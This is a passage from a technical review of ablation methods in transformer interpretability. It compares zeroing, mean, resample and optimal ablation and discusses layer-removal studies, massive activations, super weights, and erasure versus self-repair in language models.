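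In mean ablation, the choice of dataset matters more than how the outputs are pooled. If every prompt in a task calls for a person's name, a head that raises the logits of all names also does so in its average output. Replacing the head's output with its average over those prompts preserves this effect, so the head looks unimportant. Using an average over ordinary web text would probably remove most of the effect.

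The term "resample ablation" is used just as loosely. The replacement output may come from a random prompt or from a close match with only the names changed. Li and Janson treat the matched version separately and call it counterfactual ablation. It disrupts the model less because the replacement fits the surrounding sentence, but the replacement also depends on the original prompt and can leak useful information about it. Some tasks also have no matched prompt. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more token than "Paris is a city in the country of", so every position after the extra word would receive the output for a neighbouring word.

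### Lost information and misleading input

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's output does damage by deleting what the component computed about the prompt, and may do more by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. The inserted vector can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it can be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream, producing a combination that did not occur in training.

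They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, the best prediction gives each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output on the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the whole difference in loss is due to spoofing.

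Li and Janson tested how much this matters in a trained model by replacing the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, one at a time. They used the gift-recipient task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". When zeroing, they left the first token position unchanged, so the attention sink does not explain the results.

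| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage (KL) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, the least harmful constant does about a ninth of the damage that zeroing does. A bigger problem is that zeroing's ranking of the components agrees much less with the counterfactual ranking than the other methods' rankings do. Exaggerating every effect by the same factor would not change the ranking.

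In the table, optimal damage is 89% of counterfactual damage for the median component, but average optimal damage is only 12% of average counterfactual damage. A few components with very large gaps must account for most of the difference between the averages, so the averages don't describe a typical component well.

Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage usually measured. This follows from their results if one accepts their definition, which counts all damage above the minimum as spoofing. The minimum measures how well the model can do without the component when given the most helpful constant in its place. It may understate how much the model relies on the component in normal operation, because the constant was fitted to the task. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use, although they think a model is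 unlikely to have many of these for a complex task. They also note that some spoofing can remain, because there may be no constant that means "unknown" if a component always sends a definite signal.

The choice of replacement also affects judgements about circuits, which are small sets of components or connections that suffice for a task. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for the gift-recipient task by hand. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside a circuit with mean, resampled or counterfactual outputs, an automatic search found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-made one and resulted in 84–85% less damage. When they used optimal constants instead, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one resulted in only 29% less damage.

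Their second model, GPT-2 XL, gave a similar result on factual prompts. They removed the subject of the sentence from the input and measured how much of the correct answer's probability each group of layers could restore. When they obscured the subject with random noise, no group of five attention layers at the last token restored more than 20.2%. When they used an optimal constant instead, layers 30–34 restored 42.6%. The average for groups centred on layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant, so the noise had spread the apparent importance over more of the network.

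### Keeping a few components and replacing the rest

A constant that later layers depend on is especially important when a researcher removes many components at once. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tried to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts required for one task. Their procedure, which involves no retraining, starts at the last layer and replaces one component at a time. It permanently deletes a component if replacing it raises the KL divergence from the original model by less than a chosen threshold.

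One task was to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". Zeroing could remove only about 20% of the parameters (excluding the embedding matrices) before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy on the validation prompts. The model left after mean ablation had all its feed-forward layers but only 2 of its 144 heads. Attention holds about a third of these parameters, so 33% is almost the most that can be removed by cutting heads alone. If the 20% removed by zeroing had also come entirely from heads, about 58 heads would have remained.

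When the procedure could also delete feed-forward layers, mean ablation produced a model that was 66% smaller, with 3 heads and 6 feed-forward layers, and had an accuracy of 83.6%. García-Carrasco and colleagues found the same advantage for mean ablation on the gift-recipient task and on a third task, which was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

Their explanation is that zeroing disturbs later layers, including ones the task needs. In the acronym task, for example, some heads outside the known circuit pass on information about token positions. All the acronym prompts share one template, so this information should be nearly the same in each and remain in the average output. Zeroing deletes it, so the procedure has to keep the heads that supply it.

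The mean-ablated model's accuracy is less impressive because the prompts share the same template. Its constants may contain the layout of the prompts, so it might fail on an acronym in a differently worded sentence. García-Carrasco and colleagues also report that with zeroing, accuracy on the year task jumped to 100% after the procedure had removed nearly everything. They suspect that the remaining model always answered "99", which is later than any starting year in the data. The KL divergence from the original predictions would still be large, so accuracy alone would be misleading.

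Zeroing can also preserve more predictions than resampling. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies zero, mean and resample ablation to the same circuits. When the researchers removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, results from the three methods differed by at most seven percentage points. When they kept the circuit and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived under zeroing and only 3% under resampling. The paper attributes the higher figure to components that normally lower the predicted token's logit. Zeroing removes their effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

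This is the reverse of the acronym result, where zeroing was the harsher test. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose a separate set of components for each replacement, and their prompts were so similar that the average suited them all. *Through the Looking Glass* keeps the circuit fixed and changes only the replacement. The harshness of zeroing therefore depends on whether the other components mainly supplied something useful or mainly opposed the answer.

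*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts Llama models to languages with little training data. In the 3-billion-parameter model, zeroing all attention heads except one comparison set preserved about 70% of the full model's accuracy, but zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by less than 6%. The paper suggests that redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere, can produce such scores, so a good score with the other heads zeroed does not show that the model normally depends on the heads kept.

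### When the choice matters less

Zeroing and mean ablation differed little in several comparisons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% (standard deviation 6.8) with zeroing and 36.3% (standard deviation 5.9) with mean ablation, so the two results are hard to tell apart. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the first feed-forward layer as the most important component for factual recall whether outputs are zeroed, replaced with their mean or replaced with those from another prompt, though the size of the measured effects depends on the method.

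Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, offer an explanation. They found that most single entries of the vector $z$ that enters an attention layer's output projection have values spread roughly symmetrically around zero. The mean $\bar c$ of such an entry is close to zero, so replacing the entry with zero or with its mean inserts nearly the same value. When they replaced a random half of these entries in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros and 49.7% with means. Using each entry's most common value gave 51.3%, the best of the methods they tried.

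Resampling was much worse, at 18–27%, whereas in Li and Janson's experiment it did slightly less damage than zeroing. The source of the replacement values probably explains much of this difference. Li and Janson drew on other prompts from the same task, while Pochinkov and colleagues used random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text. They also replaced half of all the entries at once, which put many conflicting values into the stream.

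Ablating selected entries can also do more harm than ablating random ones whether they are replaced with zero or with their mean. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most to a grammatical contrast. Across seven models, this cut accuracy at recognising the grammatical sentence by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random entries. With mean ablation, the selected entries also produced larger drops than random ones. The study ablated entries of the residual stream, not component outputs, but a random control is useful for components too, since it should also show any general harm from zeroing.

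Zeroing, mean ablation and resampling can agree on which components matter most but still differ on subtler questions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests how well removing heads one at a time identifies backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. In GPT-2 small, the score was 0.60 with zeroing, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation.

### The case for zeroing

Zeroing is the easiest intervention to repeat exactly because it needs no reference dataset. Another laboratory only has to zero the same head at the same positions, whereas repeating a mean ablation also requires using the same average.

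García-Carrasco and colleagues also point out that zeroing a component's output is equivalent to deleting the component, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias. Damage from the loss of $\bar c$ therefore matters to a researcher who wants to know whether a layer can be removed to save memory or time, and to anyone who counts a constant contribution as part of what a component does. Mean ablation would show no effect for the constant layer described at the start of this section, although the model may depend on it heavily.

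Training can make zero a proper signal for "no information". Li and Janson discuss using dropout for this, since a model trained with it learns to treat a zero as a missing part. But the model also learns to spread each computation over many components. Training with dropout therefore makes the measurement more accurate but the model harder to divide into parts with distinct roles.

The objection to zeroing is strongest when a researcher uses zeroing to claim that a component handles particular information. It then makes sense to run mean ablation too, preferably averaging over varied text. If both methods damage the prediction, losing the constant part can't fully explain the damage. If only zeroing does, the component may supply little more than a constant. This possibility is relevant when early layers appear indispensable.

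### Scaling towards zero and towards the average

Every replacement $k$ has a gradual version, in which α mixes the original output with the replacement:

$$c_\alpha = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)k = k + \alpha(c - k)$$

Li and Janson use this formula to partially weaken connections during their circuit search. It gives ordinary scaling, $\alpha c$, when $k = 0$, and $\bar c + \alpha(c - \bar c)$, which scales only the deviation from the average, when $k = \bar c$. The second expression equals the first plus $(1-\alpha)\bar c$, so scaling towards the average is the same as ordinary scaling plus a steering vector whose strength changes with $\alpha$.

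The three-token model from the previous section shows how much this can matter. The rest of the stream was (1, 2) and the last component's output was (2, 0), which favoured token A. Suppose the component's average output is either (1, 0) or (3, 0). The table gives the logit of A minus that of B, with the final normalisation recomputed each time.

| α | Towards zero | Towards an average of (1, 0) | Towards an average of (3, 0) |
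|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.26 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 |

All three curves match the unaltered model at α = 1. With an average of (1, 0), the curve rises less steeply than under ordinary scaling, and with an average of (3, 0), it falls. The flip point is at α = 0.5 for ordinary scaling, 0 for the average of (1, 0) and 2 for the average of (3, 0).

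If the divisor of the final normalisation stays frozen at $\sigma(1)$, the slope is

$$\frac{(w_A - w_B)\cdot(c - k)}{\sigma(1)}$$

which gives 1.57, 0.78 and −0.78 for the three cases. The sign changes in the last case because the component supports A on this prompt, but by less than it usually does. Scaling down towards zero takes the support away, while scaling towards the average brings it up to its usual level. One researcher might report that the component favours A and another that it works against A, and both would have measured correctly against their own baseline.

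The two kinds of scaling differ more when α is outside the range from 0 to 1. At α = 2, ordinary scaling doubles the whole output, including the constant part, while scaling about the average doubles only the deviation from the average. If the constant part is much larger than the deviation, ordinary scaling can greatly lengthen the stream and change the normalisation divisor, while scaling about the average may hardly affect either. At α = −1, ordinary scaling gives $-c$, which reverses the whole output. Scaling about the average gives $2\bar c - c$, which keeps the constant part and reverses only what was specific to the prompt.

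*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) has evidence that the choice of replacement also affects methods for estimating which parts of a model matter. It tests each method by keeping the parts the method ranks highest and fully replacing everything else, in one test with values from another input and in another with zeros. Some gradient-based methods that did well in the first test did much worse in the second. The paper's own method, which learns its ranking from gradual versions of these replacements, did well in both.

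## Which layers matter most when zeroed

Removing one block from the middle of a language model usually changes a minority of its predictions, while removing the first block ruins nearly all of them. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using 16 models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

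### One block at a time

Lad and colleagues removed one block at a time by zeroing both its attention and feed-forward outputs, so the residual stream passed through the block unchanged ($r' = r$). They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's on one million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. Because both outputs are zero, it doesn't matter whether the removed block ran its two layers in sequence, as in GPT-2, or in parallel, as in Pythia.

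In a second experiment, they swapped pairs of adjacent blocks. Across the two experiments, models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range can only apply to the blocks that tolerate these changes, because removing or swapping the first block was catastrophic in every model. Swapping middle blocks did less damage than removing them, so a block still contributes something useful when it runs one place too early or too late. Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, also removed layers one at a time and found that removing intermediate layers had relatively little effect.

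An altered model that keeps 95% of its next-token predictions would reproduce a 100-token answer exactly only 0.6% of the time, if the changes were independent. The figures also cover the removal of only one block. Later layers may offset part of the loss, so a small effect does not mean that the block contributed little.

Without the first block, the models' predictions had very high entropy and did not settle on a single token. Lad and colleagues infer that this block extends the embedding by turning each token's vector into the form that later layers need. They describe its output as depending only on the current token. This is strictly true of the first feed-forward layer in a parallel model such as Pythia, but the first attention layer also brings in information from earlier tokens.

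The experiments used zeroing instead of mean ablation to keep the removals comparable with the swaps. Zeroing also removes a layer's average output, so some of the damage could come from losing that constant vector. Mean ablation of the first block would show how much, although in Pythia even an average output would lack the information about which token is present.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues hypothesize that models process text in four stages. To gather some of the evidence, they remove, swap or repeat blocks and test the effect. Their other measurements only show that some property of the model varies with depth.

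| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence from changing the model | Correlational evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Removing the first block ruins the predictions | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Works out meaning in context | Single blocks are removable with little damage | Word meaning is easiest to read from the stream near the middle |
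| Prediction ensembling | Combines many signals into candidate next tokens | Single blocks are removable with little damage | Intermediate predictions become more confident, and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Suppresses unlikely tokens | Repeating late blocks lowers the entropy | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common, and feed-forward outputs grow |

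Models tolerate the loss of a block from either of the two middle stages, but not the loss of the first block, so removing blocks does not distinguish the middle stages from each other. Swapping layers gives some evidence of a change around the midpoint. Lad and colleagues compared the outputs of swapped layers with their normal outputs in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the earlier region, a feed-forward layer that ran one position early produced an output more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual output. In the later region, feed-forward layers produced their usual outputs wherever they ran. The comparison measures the vectors that the layers add, not how those vectors affect the prediction.

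Most of the evidence for the middle stages comes from probes and the logit lens. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. This shows that the information is present there, but the model may not use it. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate depth, as if the model ended there. The entropy of the resulting predictions stays high until about the midpoint and then falls steadily. Early layers may still prepare information that later layers use, even though the unembedding matrix cannot yet turn it into a prediction.

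The neuron counts are also indirect evidence, because Lad and colleagues classified neurons from their weights, multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix. Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens are most common at roughly 85% of the model's depth, and suppressing neurons outnumber them at the end. To test whether such neurons act as an ensemble, they trained probes on 32 of them to predict whether the next token ended in "-ing". Groups of promoting neurons did better than single ones, but the probe learned its own way of combining the neurons, so the result does not establish that the model combines them similarly.

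The sharpening stage has more direct support. Running a group of late blocks twice lowered the entropy of the predictions more than repeating earlier blocks did. Repeating blocks at 80–90% of a model's depth also improved some benchmark scores. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may contribute to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

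### Attention layers and feed-forward layers

Removing a whole block doesn't show whether its attention layer or its feed-forward layer caused the damage. Researchers who wanted faster models have removed the two types separately, and both studies below found that many attention layers could be removed with little effect on benchmark scores.

*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) selects layers by depth in Llama 2 models and finds that dropping the deeper attention layers without retraining lowers performance only marginally. Removing a third of the attention layers from the 13-billion-parameter model lowered its average score on a collection of benchmarks by 1.8%, though another published abstract of the paper gives 0.9% for what appears to be the same experiment.

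He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, selected layers by how little they changed the stream. If $x$ is the stream before a layer and $y$ the stream after the layer has added its output, the importance score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

This score is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. For the three-token model used earlier, adding (2, 0) to (1, 2) gives (3, 2) and a score of 0.13. Adding (1, 2) instead would double the stream and give a score of zero. The normalisation at the entrance to later layers similarly removes length. But the score measures only the immediate change, and a small change of direction could have a large effect on a later layer that is sensitive to it.

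He and colleagues calculated the scores once, then removed the lowest-scoring layers all at once. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on eight benchmarks. Llama 2 13B has 40 blocks and Mistral 7B has 32.

| Removed | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 4 attention layers | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| 8 attention layers | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 12 attention layers | – | 67.3 |
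| 16 attention layers | 66.1 | – |
| 20 attention layers | 64.9 | – |
| 4 feed-forward layers | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 8 feed-forward layers | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 4 whole blocks | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| 8 whole blocks | 60.7 | 58.6 |

Llama 2 13B lost less accuracy without half of its attention layers than without eight of its feed-forward layers. Size explains some of the difference, because a feed-forward layer in this model has about twice as many parameters as an attention layer. But removing 16 attention layers lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, while removing eight feed-forward layers, which have a similar number of parameters in total, lowered it by 6.3 points.

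The comparison covers only the most removable layers of each type. A low-scoring attention layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. Attention may have more such layers than feed-forward because its outputs are smaller, or because many heads attend mainly to the first token and add nearly the same vector each time. He and colleagues also examined checkpoints saved during training and found that attention was redundant throughout.

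In Mistral, removing eight feed-forward layers did more damage than removing eight whole blocks, even though removing a block also removes its attention layer. The method scores blocks and feed-forward layers separately, so it may have removed different feed-forward layers in the two cases. Alternatively, keeping an attention layer without its feed-forward layer may hurt predictions more than removing both, because the layer that normally processes the attention output is gone. Removing the same eight feed-forward layers with and without their attention layers would distinguish these explanations.

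Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* extends them to Llama 3 70B, which ran 43.4% faster with a 1.8% loss of performance. It is uncertain how well the results apply to newer designs such as Qwen3.5, in which only one layer in four uses full attention and the others use linear attention, which needs less computation. If only the full-attention layers can look up any earlier token exactly, zeroing them may do more harm.

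### What benchmark accuracy can hide

In all eight of He and colleagues' benchmarks, the model chooses among a few fixed answers. The score, like the most probable token, stays the same when the distribution shifts without changing the model's choice. Averaging the scores also hides differences between tasks. Removing eight feed-forward layers lowered Mistral 7B's score from 83.2% to 33.6% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest of four continuations. Its score stayed at 66.8% on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

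Benchmark accuracy can understate how much zeroing damages a model's next-token predictions. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed only two individual weights in OLMo-7B. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, which means the loss rose from 2.26 to 10.65 nats. The model had almost entirely lost its ability to predict ordinary text, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

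A small loss of benchmark accuracy after attention removal shows that the model can choose among the benchmark's answers almost as well without those layers. Showing that the layers hardly affect next-token prediction also requires the KL divergence between the original and modified models' predictions, which Lad and colleagues report. However, the average KL divergence doesn't show how the effect of removing a feed-forward layer varies from token to token.

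### The critical layers depend on the task

A layer that can be removed with little effect on one benchmark may be essential on another. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed one block at a time in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH500, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

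Removing layer 23 of Qwen or layers 15 and 18 of Llama reduced accuracy on mathematics by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest losses were 10–30%. Both models also failed to produce coherent text without certain very early layers, so the difference between tasks concerns the middle and late layers.

Nepal and colleagues repeated the test on versions of both models that had been trained further on instructions, on another model's answers, or by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers remained critical in every version, which supports their conclusion that the pattern forms during initial training, at least in these two model families.

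The relative importance of attention and feed-forward layers varied between blocks. In Qwen's block 23 and Llama's block 15, removing either one caused part of the damage done by removing the whole block. In Llama's block 18, removing the feed-forward layer was about as harmful as removing the whole block, while removing attention had little effect. Ranking Llama's attention layers by the effect of removing them would therefore not show that block 18 is critical.

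The paper describes the critical layers as specialised for mathematical reasoning, but its sample answers suggest a narrower role in arithmetic. One problem is to find how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently, found the correct rate of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the correct division, 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also used sensible steps, but it calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Both answers look like failures of arithmetic in an otherwise reasonable plan, though two examples are too few to establish this.

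The length of the answers could also exaggerate the contrast with TriviaQA. A mathematics solution depends on many tokens, and a model that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time completes only 36% of solutions without an error. A factual answer may need just one name, and Nepal and colleagues accepted any response that contained the correct one. Answer length does not explain why removing layer 23 does more damage than removing its neighbours, but it may make the gap between the tasks much larger in accuracy than in next-token predictions. Measuring the KL divergence on mathematical and factual text with the same layer removed would test this.

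Nepal and colleagues tentatively suggest why the critical layers are where they are. They grouped the tokens of a long mathematics prompt by the similarity of their vectors and found that the groups changed most in the same regions, layers 20–25 in Qwen and 13–18 in Llama. The groups changed little on a factual prompt. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. It is again correlational and uses one prompt for each task.

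### Why damage to an early feed-forward layer can be abrupt

The early-layer failures that Nepal and colleagues observed came mainly from removing feed-forward layers. Removing the feed-forward part of Qwen's layer 1 or Llama's layer 2 caused complete failure, while removing attention in the same layers did less harm. Part of the reason is probably that such feed-forward layers can write a few extremely large values into the residual stream.

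Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few entries of the residual stream, which they named massive activations, are far larger than the others, in some cases 100,000 times larger. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in dimensions 1,415 and 2,533 of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stay nearly the same whatever the input, and they cause attention heads to concentrate on the tokens that carry them, which produces the attention sink.

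The large values originate inside an early feed-forward layer, in the vector between its matrices, according to *House of Cards* (2024). Llama and many other recent models use a gated feed-forward layer, which has two first matrices instead of one:

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised input, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single entry of the layer's input controls whether massive activations appear. The formula shows how this is possible. Suppose that one entry, with value $v$, dominates the input, and that neuron $j$ connects to it with weights $g_j$ and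 $u_j$ in the two first matrices. If $w_j$ is the neuron's output vector, then

$$m \approx v^2 \sum_{j:\, v g_j > 0} g_j u_j\, w_j$$

The output grows with the square of the controlling entry $v$, so doubling $v$ quadruples the output. Mao and colleagues describe the same limit as a quadratic form that mixes a few columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ whose weight is already concentrated in the entries where massive activations occur. Because the output depends so strongly on $v$, zeroing an earlier component could also prevent the massive activations, even though that component never writes a large value itself.

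Massive activations in the stream affect later layers through normalisation. If a stream vector has 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1, and one of them is set to 1,000, the root mean square becomes 15.7. After normalisation (with a gain of 1), the large entry is 63.9 and the others have shrunk to about a sixteenth of their size. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same vector at this position whatever the token is. Zeroing the early layer removes the large entry, and the remaining entries return to full size. Every later attention layer then receives a vector unlike the usual one at a token that many of its heads rely on.

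The same arithmetic shows why the damage might be sudden as α approaches zero. At α = 0.5, the large entry is cut to 500, but its value after normalisation is still 63.5. That value is 53.9 at α = 0.1, 9.9 at α = 0.01, and zero at α = 0. In this simplified case, halving the layer's output hardly changes the large entry that later layers receive, and most of the fall happens below α = 0.1.

Massive activations can also cause failures when α is above 1, because they can overflow the number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that those in Gemma 3 exceeded the range of float16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is about 65,500, and turned into infinities. An experimenter who amplifies a layer in float16 could mistake an overflow for a threshold in the model, so the run is worth repeating at higher precision.

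Zeroing and mean ablation can also give different results for massive activations, because these are nearly constant. Mean ablation preserves the large entry at the first token if the average is taken separately for each position, but not if it is pooled over all positions. If the entry is 1,000 at the first of 512 positions and close to zero elsewhere, the pooled average is about 2, so the replacement removes the massive activation almost as thoroughly as zeroing does. Leaving the first position unaltered is a useful control here too, although it does not preserve a massive activation at a later full stop.

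### Single weights whose removal breaks a model

Researchers have traced some massive activations to individual weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one parameter out of billions could raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They called these parameters super weights and located them using the large activations that appear in a single run of the model.

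Zagitov and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B collapses when they prune an early feed-forward layer, which contains the model's super weight at row 2,533 and column 7,890 of $W_{\text{down}}$. In the layer's output, $m_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j$, each weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the activation $h_j$ of neuron $j$, and the result is added to entry $i$ of the residual stream. The super weight therefore contributes directly to entry 2,533, one of the two entries in which Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

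Zeroing a whole feed-forward layer also removes its super weight's contribution. The resulting collapse in predictions may come almost entirely from losing that contribution, so a researcher can't infer from it what the layer's thousands of other neurons do. To find out, a researcher could zero all but the one or two largest entries of the layer's output and measure how much the predictions change.

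Yu and colleagues also tested scaling the super weight. Unlike scaling the whole layer, this changes only the term $W_{ij} h_j$ in one entry of the output. *The Super-Weight Phenomenon*, a company blog post about their paper, reports that slight scaling could improve accuracy, but doesn't give the size of the effect. If this is right, the trained value is not exactly the best one for the benchmarks they used.

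Subramanian and colleagues attempted a replication on ten models. For five of them, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. For the other five, they zeroed the two largest weights they could find.

| Model | Weights chosen by | Number zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Activations | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | Activations | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
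| Phi-3-mini | Activations | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Activations | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Activations | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Magnitude | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Magnitude | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5 → 74.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3 → 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Magnitude | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8 → 76.8 |
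| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Magnitude | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9 → 85.8 |

The first five results confirm the original finding. The paper presents the other five as evidence that not all language models have the same weakness, but this conclusion is premature because the selection method changed. A very large weight has little effect if its neuron is rarely active. Zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5 1.5B was harmless, even though their magnitude is 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. This shows that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights. A search based on activations could determine whether these newer models contain any.

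Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest activations in all 1,000 text samples they tried. These weights lie in layers 1 to 12 of the 16-layer model, so unusually large activations also occur beyond the first layers. However, the zeroing experiment on this model covered only two weights.

In models that mix linear and full attention, the sensitive places recur throughout the network. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found massive activations that peak immediately before each full-attention layer. They found this pattern in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. When they trained small models with the full-attention layer at different depths, the peak moved with the layer.

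Su and colleagues then deleted the four largest entries at the input to every full-attention layer in six research models. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks fell by 21.9% to 63.6%. The test did not zero whole components, and the research models were far smaller than the largest public ones. Still, the result suggests that zeroing a layer just before full attention in a hybrid model could be as risky as zeroing an early feed-forward layer in an ordinary transformer.

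## Why removing a component can change little

Lad and colleagues found that most middle blocks can be removed one at a time without changing most of a model's top predictions. A total effect this small has three possible explanations. The component may have added nothing that mattered for the prediction. Another component may already have supplied the same contribution. Or the contribution may have mattered, but later parts of the model changed their behaviour when it was removed.

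The residual stream is a sum, so removing one of two duplicate components still removes that component's full contribution. If two heads each add 4 to a logit difference, removing one lowers the difference by 4, however similar the heads are. The duplicate hides this loss only where something saturates. A probability close to 1, for example, barely changes when the logit difference falls. A later component can also saturate. If a neuron is fully active whenever either of two heads detects a name, removing one head does not change the neuron's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* notes that standard searches for circuits can miss such either-or paths.

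A researcher can distinguish the three cases by freezing every later component at its original output and repeating the removal. If predictions now get worse, the later components had been compensating for the removal. If they don't, the researcher can remove the suspected duplicate as well. Removing two duplicates together harms predictions far more than their separate effects suggest, while removing a component that contributed nothing adds no harm in any combination.

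### Erasure and self-repair

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that later components can cancel a removal in two different ways. An input $u$ sets an early component's output to $x = u$, a later component adds $f$, and the model's output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

The researcher removes the early component by setting $x = 0$. This leaves $y$ unchanged if $f = -x$ (erasure), or if $f = 0$ when $x = u$ and $f = u$ otherwise (self-repair).

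| | $f$, intact | $y$, intact | $f$, after removal | $y$, after removal | $y$, after removal with $f$ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $-u$ |
| Self-repair | 0 | $u$ | $u$ | $u$ | 0 |

In both rows the total effect is zero and the direct effect is $-u$, so these two measurements do not distinguish erasure from self-repair. The intact run does, because in it an erasing component already counteracts the early component, while a repairing component is inactive.

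Erasure requires only $x$, but self-repair requires $u$ itself, which the later component must get another way once $x$ is gone. This is quite possible in a language model, since a later attention head can look up a name in the prompt just as an earlier one did.

### Compensation between whole layers

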